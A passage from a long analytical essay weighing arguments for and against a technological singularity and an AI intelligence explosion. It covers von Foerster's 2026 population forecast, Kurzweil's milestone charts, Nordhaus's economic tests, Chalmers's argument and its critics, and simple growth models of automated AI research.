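Such a projection has already reached its date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with a forecast that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They reasoned that people, unlike most animals, communicate and co-operate, so a larger population can become better at supporting itself. They then fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population:

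N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>,

where N is the population and t the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves.

The typical error was about 7 per cent on their own data. The table compares the formula with Kremer's estimates up to 1990 and with rounded United Nations figures after that.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
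|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| One day before the date | about 60 trillion | about 8.3 billion |

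The formula's estimates were too low for the ancient world, at least by Kremer's figures, but they were remarkably good for the thirty years after publication. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. On 13 November 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion.

Accounts differ on when population left the curve. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) gives about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of the forecast in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots the curve against data, puts the departure around 2000. The total probably dropped below the curve in the mid-1990s. The growth rate had fallen behind about twenty years earlier, but population had started out ahead of the curve, so the total took longer to drop below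 it. Under the formula, growth should have risen from 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s to 2.4 per cent in the 1980s, but according to Kremer's figures it fell from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent.

The growth rate peaked in 1963, three years after the paper came out, and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026). For thirty years after the peak, the forecast would still have looked accurate to anyone who watched only the total.

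*End of the world in 2026?* says the model failed because it had no limit on resources. Such a limit would have stopped the curve eventually, but growth slowed because people had fewer children while they were getting richer, not because food was running out. Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) attributes much of the earlier growth to medicine, sanitation and better food supplies, which allowed more children to survive. Families then chose to have fewer, and contraception and the move to cities sped up the change.

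Kremer had given much the same explanation in 1993. In a more general version of his model, incomes can rise, and population growth eventually slows because richer people have fewer children. A larger population still produces more ideas, but those ideas no longer make the population grow faster. His explanation of why growth accelerated therefore also indicated where the acceleration might end.

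Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. The margin covered scatter in the population estimates but not the far larger risk that the formula would stop applying. They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the equation to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. These calculations show only that earlier fits would have agreed with their own, not that the predictions were becoming more accurate.

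### Chosen milestones and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who specialises in forecasting, compiled lists of milestones that Kurzweil drew on, but later became a critic of Kurzweil, disputing both the choice of milestones and the shape of the curve. The method works only if the milestones are about equally important, and nobody has a scale for comparing the importance of the first multicellular life with that of the personal computer.

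People also remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a chronicler in the year 1500 listed one great event from 10 years earlier, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between the events would be 9,000, 900 and 90 years. On Kurzweil's axes they would form a straight line, and change would seem to be accelerating towards 1500. History will seem to accelerate towards the present for anyone, at any date, whose list thins out in this way. Using fifteen lists guards against one author's quirks but not against a bias that all the authors share.

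Kremer's population figures still show that the acceleration is real, and they don't depend on anyone's judgment of which events were important. The milestone chart adds little to them.

Modis's second objection is that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the standard S-curve, the proportional growth rate is still 99 per cent of its initial value when the quantity reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, and 90 per cent when it reaches 10 per cent. Someone with only the early data would have great difficulty telling the S-curve from an exponential, let alone working out where the ceiling is.

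In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. He preferred the S-curve and concluded that change was already at its fastest and would slow. By the same reasoning, he concluded that we are about halfway through the life of the universe. It is hard to see how such milestones could reveal that, so his fit seems to have the same weakness as Kurzweil's.

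Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and that the sequence as a whole keeps accelerating. This is a fair description of computing so far, but a successor isn't guaranteed each time. On the other hand, an S-curve implies only that growth must stop somewhere. If the ceiling for machine intelligence is far above the human level, an intelligence explosion in Good's sense could happen long before the curve flattens.

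### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asks what we should already see if a singularity were near. He defines a singularity as a point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth rise sharply. He argues that this depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as human labour. If it replaces them poorly, the economy stays limited by whatever computers cannot do, however cheap computers become. If it replaces them well enough, growth can accelerate even though the technology improves at a constant rate.

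*Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Hanson, describes a typical simulation in which the amount of labour stays constant and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs, is 1.25. Any value above 1 means that capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more productive. The 10 per cent improvement on its own would take about 35 years to raise that share from a third to a half, so even an economy on its way to a singularity could look fairly normal for decades.

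Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity, and Hanson counts four that point against one. Productivity growth, for example, should be accelerating but has been slowing. Capital's share of income should be heading towards 100 per cent, but workers still receive more than half. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the EA Forum, summarises the verdict as no singularity before 2100.

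These tests are better evidence than a chart of milestones because they could have come out in favour of a singularity. But Nordhaus used data from before today's AI systems, and a change that began inside a few research laboratories would be slow to show up in national statistics. Someone who expects a sudden intelligence explosion could reasonably say that the economy will look normal until shortly before it happens. People who argue from long-run growth can't give the same reply, because if the acceleration of the last 12,000 years is leading to a singularity, it should be visible in the kind of figures Nordhaus examined.

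### Is it a matter of faith?

In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that people who believe in a singularity do so on faith. They compare this to belief in miracles, since both concern events that are momentous, unseen and remote in time. Such a belief could still be rational if it followed from premises we had reason to accept, or if there were enough evidence for it. They conclude that belief in the singularity meets neither standard, but they don't claim that a singularity won't happen.

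This is a fair criticism of anyone who is sure that the singularity will arrive in 2045. It is much less convincing against Roodman, who publishes his data, tests his model and reports where it fails. It also has little force against people who give a singularity, say, a one in ten chance. They need only enough evidence to make that estimate reasonable, and they can take the possibility seriously without faith.

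Proponents also point out that confident doubts about AI have a poor record. In 1997, after Deep Blue won at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but it took nineteen. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI system's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent, but the best system scored 50 per cent.

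Optimists have also made wrong predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The sceptics' mistakes are a good reason not to dismiss a singularity just because it sounds absurd or experts doubt it, but they don't make any particular growth curve more reliable.

### When extrapolation is evidence

A growth curve deserves weight as evidence about the future if we have reason to think the mechanism behind it still works, its range of forecasts allows for the curve having the wrong shape, and it makes a prediction that could prove wrong well before the final date.

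A growth curve deserves more trust when we know its mechanism, because we can check whether the mechanism is still in place. Kremer's mechanism was a loop in which people produced ideas and ideas made it possible to feed more people. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that this pattern reversed in the last century, as women had fewer children and living standards rose. AI could close the loop again. If machines can do research, a richer world can build more researchers without waiting for the population to grow. This is the best reason to think the old curve might be relevant again, but we have to study the machines to find out whether it is true, because population figures from the year 1500 can't settle it.

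The range of predicted dates should be much wider than the statistical error. Roodman gives a median date of 2047 with a standard error of eight years. When he ended the same series in 2000, the median was 2031, so nineteen more years of data made the date sixteen years later. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola, which he rejected, became infinite in 2004. Because Roodman's date moved later almost as fast as time passed, the range should include the possibility that the predicted event never happens.

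The last condition is the easiest to check. Hanson's model from 2000 implies that the world economy should have been growing by 5 to 6 per cent a year by 2020. According to Roodman's figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 per cent a year, so that version of the model has done poorly. Roodman's own model gives a 50 per cent chance that annual growth will reach 30 per cent by 2043. If growth is still around 3 per cent in the late 2030s, that will be strong evidence against the model. Kurzweil's milestone chart makes no comparable prediction, because whatever happens, someone can choose another milestone that falls on the line.

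## The argument that smarter machines build smarter machines

AI could restart the old acceleration only if it became good at improving AI. Good thought this would follow almost automatically once a machine surpassed us at everything, because designing machines is one of the things we do. The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+". He calls a system "AI++" if it is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

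1. Absent defeaters, people will build human-level AI before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he makes a much weaker claim than Good or Vinge did. If AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, a figure he uses as an illustration, getting there from the human level in thirty years would take growth of about 17 per cent a year, which is slower than most people imagine an explosion to be.

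A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation, or a motive to prevent AI+, though he isn't sure a ban could last. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they thought the United States wouldn't attempt one, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

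Counting resource shortages as defeaters makes the conclusion harder to refute but less informative. If a shortage of electricity stopped progress a little above the human level, Chalmers could still say there would have been AI++ without the shortage. He admits that the line is blurry between a shortage that prevents an ability from being used and one that means the ability never existed.

### Reaching the human level and passing it

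Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with whole brain emulation. If the brain is a machine and people can eventually emulate it, the emulation will be about as intelligent as the original. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom object that our existence is poor evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Even if it took extraordinary luck, we would still find ourselves on one of the rare planets where it happened. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the appeal to evolution a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

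In 2010, David Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Progress since then has made it much easier to believe that AI will reach that level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level, but disputes the growth in intelligence that proponents expect afterwards.

The second premise requires people to build human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate emulation of an ordinary brain would still have ordinary intelligence. Machine learning looks much more promising,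 because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Today's models learn largely from human writing, and imitation might take them to about the human level and little further, a complication Chalmers did not discuss. Training on the output of earlier models is not an easy substitute for human writing. Zhang and colleagues describe how successive generations trained this way can lose variety and get worse, a problem called model collapse. But models can learn from their own attempts where a program can check the answer, as in games, mathematics and much of programming. So the premise looks sound for those subjects and less certain for the rest.

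The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the second premise requires only a small extension, and he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods after that. Each step requires a method that can still be improved, but the method can change from step to step.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is the hardest to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can build is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than people's best design, which is the machine itself. After 49 such generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent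 as people.

But if each percentage gain is only half the previous one, there is no explosion, even though every machine is better than its designer. Gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on never raise intelligence more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations follow.

Chalmers's argument requires only that one line of machines keep building smarter successors until it reaches superintelligence.

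The argument assumes that we can measure and compare intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present it, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers gives a partial answer in his paper. The argument works for any ability, such as programming, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. Other abilities will explode too if they rise with that one. Chalmers counts the possibility that they may not as a separate obstacle, since machines could become extremely good programmers and remain poor at science or at making peace.

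A program can far surpass humans at a task without setting off runaway self-improvement. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. This created a feedback loop, because better play gave it better games to learn from. It overtook the strongest existing chess program after about four hours, but its progress had nearly levelled off by the time training ended, after nine. Getting better at chess did not improve its learning algorithm, because choosing good moves is a different skill from designing chess programs, and people still had to do the design work.

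Chalmers offers little evidence that machine design would be different. His main example is that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability. Both criticisms seem right, at least in that the example tells us almost nothing about the fortieth generation of machines. Chalmers knew how much depended on the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

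A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher would be better than all existing teachers at everything they do, including training teachers, so it would train even better ones and set off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the brain would probably make the gains shrink. Machines may escape those limits, since engineers can give a program more memory or rewrite it. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't show that either explosion would happen. To show that an intelligence explosion would happen, we need evidence about machine design.

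### Whether the gains would shrink

Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He considers it extraordinary to claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. This is a reason for low confidence in the claim, but he doesn't present it as proof that an explosion is impossible. The objection applies fully to a predicted thousandfold gain in months, but less to Chalmers's timescale of decades.

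Thorstad's objection that good ideas get harder to find could count against any intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI researchers would face it too.

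The best reply is that AI could increase the number of researchers faster than the problems get harder. Moore's law continued through that eighteenfold decline because companies put far more effort into research. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, then each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. With twice the computing power, a company could run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast. If they did close to twice the useful work, they would more than make up for the extra 14 per cent.

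That condition is far from certain, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same equipment, and progress in chips may be a poor guide to progress in intelligence. But the objection is decisive only if the difficulty of research rises faster than the effort put into it, and the figures for drugs and chips don't show that this would happen once machines supply the effort.

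Thorstad is more convincing against Bostrom, whose argument requires progress to become easier as machines improve. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom bases this assumption on Moore's law, which he treats as a steady doubling that took roughly constant effort. But the effort grew enormously, so the history of chips suggests that recalcitrance rises. Correcting this removes Bostrom's reason for expecting such a fast explosion, but slower growth could still make machines far more intelligent than us.

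Current systems do show shrinking gains. In one method that Zhang and colleagues review, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, but they stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, these revisions often make the answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, depends on tests that people designed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that these systems are below a threshold. They take the idea from von Neumann, who thought that a machine below some critical complexity could build only machines simpler than itself, but that above it the process could become "explosive". If they are right, the failures of present systems are weak evidence about systems above the threshold. But the threshold for AI is an analogy, and nobody has measured where it is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the objections of the computer scientist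 Toby Walsh, who thinks it anthropocentric to put the threshold near the human level. Chalmers can agree, since he allows that self-improvement could start well below that level.

### What faster thinking cannot hurry

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of the steps in a computation become almost instantaneous while the rest take as long as before, so the whole computation becomes only ten times faster. For AI, the slow steps include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. This is mainly an objection to how quickly machines could improve, because a bottleneck delays the next generation but prevents an intelligence explosion only if nobody can ease it or find a way around it.

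Luuk (2026), who works at the drug company Pfizer, concentrates on experiments in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He simulates an agent that looks for improvements by testing hypotheses. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random, and every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent with a probability of 90 per cent can be at most nine times as fast as one with 10 per cent, and in the simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis still needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when each test was a hundred times quicker.

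The ninefold cap follows from how Luuk defined intelligence. His agents can't invent a quicker test or learn more from old data, which are among the first things a superintelligence would try. Still, his distinction between slow and quick tests is useful for thinking about AI research, which has both. A program can test a small code change in seconds, but a large training run takes weeks or months, and building a chip factory takes years. Luuk accepts that his argument is weaker in purely digital fields.

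Proponents sometimes overlook such waits. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. But much of those five years went into building reactors and separating uranium, so the being might finish the physics in a second and still have to wait for the factories.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, which is the time one turn of the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. If training a successor always took at least a week, for example, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not reach infinity at a finite date.

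### Does speed explode, or intelligence?

Some arguments for a singularity are really about speed. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter (2012) asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* whether anyone would become more intelligent in this process.

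Hutter considers a simulated society whose members and surroundings all keep speeding up at the same rate. The members notice no change, except that the world outside their computer seems to slow down. People outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow. Neither group observes an intelligence explosion, and Hutter concludes that one might occur without anyone being able to observe it. He also thinks an explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms.

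Chalmers replied that the speed-up would probably be uneven, leaving slower processes for comparison, and that better algorithms would make a difference people could recognise. What we call the result also matters less than it seems, because a program that did a century of good research in a year would transform our lives even if it never had a thought beyond us. But speed alone wouldn't give us the kind of superhuman mind Vinge meant, as he showed with his example of a dog's mind run at high speed.

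Thorstad doubts that extra computing power produces much more intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in each case computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

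This comparison is unreliable because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the expected ratio of their score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Chalmers likewise concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another on which it doesn't.

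So it is better to ask what machines can do and what the next improvement requires. Thorstad has a point that if each further step in ability takes ten times the computing power, an explosion driven by hardware alone would soon become too expensive. This doesn't rule out an explosion driven by better algorithms.

He also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits overheat, and new chip plants cost billions. These constraints limit how far an explosion could go with a given technology and slow progress while engineers look for another. Hutter adds that intelligence itself may have a ceiling. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no player can improve on, and so does chess, although no computer could work it out in practice. If the same is true of the real world, intelligence can't rise forever.

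Either kind of ceiling prevents an explosion only if it is close to our own level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. Hutter agrees that we are probably far below it, but admits he can't rule out that we are close to it.

### One mind or a whole civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of a mind that improves itself in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, which includes the claims that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our environment, not our brain, is now the bottleneck. Chollet sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he notes that children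 who grow up without human culture never develop normal human intelligence.

Chollet argues that there is no general intelligence, so there can be no explosion of it. His main support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that our world isn't a random draw from all possible problems. He compares ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which works only for a coin with that bias. A better rule estimates the bias from past throws, so it works for any biased coin. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Each method is more general than the last in a world that contains patterns, and Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion needs only this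 kind of generality. In reply to Chollet's octopus example, he says that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learned to fly aircraft.

Chollet's point about culture is stronger. Chalmers says that developers can give AI a body and a society if it needs them, and today's models have already absorbed much of our culture by reading it. But no single person has ever designed a mind greater than a human one. Thousands of people build each leading AI system, using chips that many thousands more design and make. Chalmers's argument starts with a machine more intelligent than its creator, but a machine slightly more intelligent than any person may still be much less capable than the community that built it, and so have no obvious advantage in designing the next one.

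The natural answer is to run thousands of copies. Yudkowsky says it matters little whether we think of a machine as one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole pursues its goals coherently. Using copies repairs the argument, but the explosion then depends on having enough computers to run them and on the copies working well together. Hutter sees no clear sign that larger groups make more intelligent decisions.

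Chollet also looked at systems that already improve themselves. Scientists invent instruments and computers that make further science easier, and their number has grown enormously, yet he judges that science advances at a roughly constant pace. Mind Matters (2018), a site sceptical of machine minds, reports that he expects intelligence to grow linearly for the same reason. If he is right, this is evidence against an intelligence explosion. But his judgment requires a scale for the importance of discoveries, which is as hard to find as a scale for Kurzweil's milestones. Science has also always depended on people, who take decades to train. Machines would shorten that step, so the past pace of science may be a poor guide to how fast machines would improve.

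Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in one place or across a whole economy. Yudkowsky thought a single project could leave everyone else behind. He argued that fairly modest changes to the brain had separated us from chimpanzees and given us vastly more power over the world, and that an AI could make such changes to itself. In a text from that year, which Luuk quotes, he expected self-improvement past a critical point to reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". Hanson answered that progress usually comes from many small innovations by many people, who sell, copy and combine them. He expected a leading project to get most of its improvements from others, who would also get many of the project's own.

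Later events have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The most capable systems learn many skills through one general training process, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's expectation that progress would depend on accumulating a lot of specialised content. But several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, and all of them depend on a worldwide industry for their chips, much as Hanson would have expected. Neither fact shows what would happen if an AI system could do all of its developers' research.

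Hanson complained in a comment on Chalmers's paper that its conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's own model allows the whole economy to accelerate together, with output perhaps doubling every few weeks in the next phase of growth.

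## When feedback produces runaway growth: the mathematics

Whether machines that improve machines would set off an explosion depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Most mathematical models of the question start from one equation:

dA/dt = k · A<sup>r</sup>.

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r describes how strongly the speed of progress depends on the capability already reached. If r is negative, progress slows as capability rises. An r of 0 gives linear growth, an r of 1 gives exponential growth, and values in between give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

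The time each doubling takes shows why the threshold is at 1. After A doubles, it grows 2<sup>r</sup> times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the last one. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. With r at 2, each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

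Any value of r above 1 has this effect, but the date can be far off. If the first doubling takes a year, the quantity becomes infinite after about 15 years when r is 1.1 and about 145 years when r is 1.01.

### Replacing researchers with software

This equation doesn't explain why r should have any particular value. Several recent models of AI therefore borrow an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

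dA/dt = δ · L<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>1−β</sup>.

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41 per cent faster. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, like the fish in Thorstad's pond. With a fixed number of researchers, technology can't even grow exponentially, because 1 − β is below 1. It grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does too.

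To apply this to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power can supply. Let C be the total computing power available. The amount of AI labour is then L = C · A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

If C stays fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, so the equation reduces to the first one with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if β is larger.

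Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, which makes progress 41 per cent faster. But the easiest ideas are now gone, which cuts the percentage growth rate by 24 per cent. Overall, software improves about 7 per cent faster than before. If β is 0.6, the cut is 34 per cent, and software improves about 7 per cent more slowly. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

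| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r in the growth equation | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time to improve 32-fold | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| Time to improve about a thousandfold | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time to improve about a millionfold | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |
| Time to reach infinity | 14.9 years | never |

The two cases look much alike for the first few years, even though only one of them is an explosion.

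Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, state the same condition as a ratio, which they also call r. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In Jones's equation, steady growth requires L<sup>λ</sup> to rise at the same rate as A<sup>β</sup>, so the ratio is λ/β. It is 1.25 in the first example and 0.83 in the second. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe this ratio in terms of growth rates. If research inputs grow by 10 per cent a year and the ratio is 1.25, the technology improves by 12.5 per cent a year. The ratio and the exponent both have their threshold at 1, but they are different numbers, so an estimate of one can't be used directly as an estimate of the other.

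Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

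Growth that fizzles can still be fast. In another of their examples, the first doubling takes a month and the ratio is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 32-fold in ten months. If the ratio is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to lower the ratio before that happens.

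They acknowledge that the evidence for this type of equation is weak. The costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a fairly steady proportion with each doubling of the total number produced, but that pattern partly reflects practice in manufacturing, and software research may not follow it. They think their formula is more plausible than the main alternatives, but that choosing the wrong one could overturn their analysis.

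The model also leaves out gains in intelligence. It describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same ability. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI governance at Oxford, calls this a labour explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He treats it as something of a lower bound on growth, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more. This is reasonable if the model is right about efficiency, but if efficiency gains ran out early, the model could overestimate growth.

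### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equations so far, anything that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is only a consequence of raising A to a power. He considers the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that connects capability with the speed of progress. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed, so the time needed to reach infinity is

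t* = ∫ dA / f(A),

added up from the starting level to infinity. Growth is singular if this total is finite and the speed never drops to zero on the way.

If f(A) is A · log A, for example, the percentage growth rate rises by about the same amount with every doubling. The doublings get shorter roughly in line with the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Growth is therefore faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite because the series has no finite total. If the doublings took exactly those fractions of a year, more than 12,000 would happen in the first ten years, and the difference between this and a true singularity would hardly matter to anyone living through it.

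Such a rule could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A. But even slightly diminishing returns would reduce growth to exponential or slower, so Ord considers this a narrow possibility.

He later discovered that Kurzweil had suggested the same formula in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred it because it avoids a literal infinity, and he couldn't see how a finite world would produce unlimited knowledge or computation.

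### Feedback that runs in steps

All of these equations assume that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone stands too close to a loudspeaker, the sound has to travel back to the microphone before it is amplified again. Each trip takes a fraction of a second, so we hear a smooth howl. In AI, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to its successor, and that can take months or years.

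If this delay, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, growth can't be singular, however large the gains are. Suppose AI starts at level 1 and each year gains the square of its current level. The levels at the end of each year are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite after any number of years. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year.

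A shrinking doubling time doesn't change this. In the fifth year of that example, AI doubles nearly eleven times, or about once every five weeks, compared with once in the first year. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero while the generation time stays at one year.

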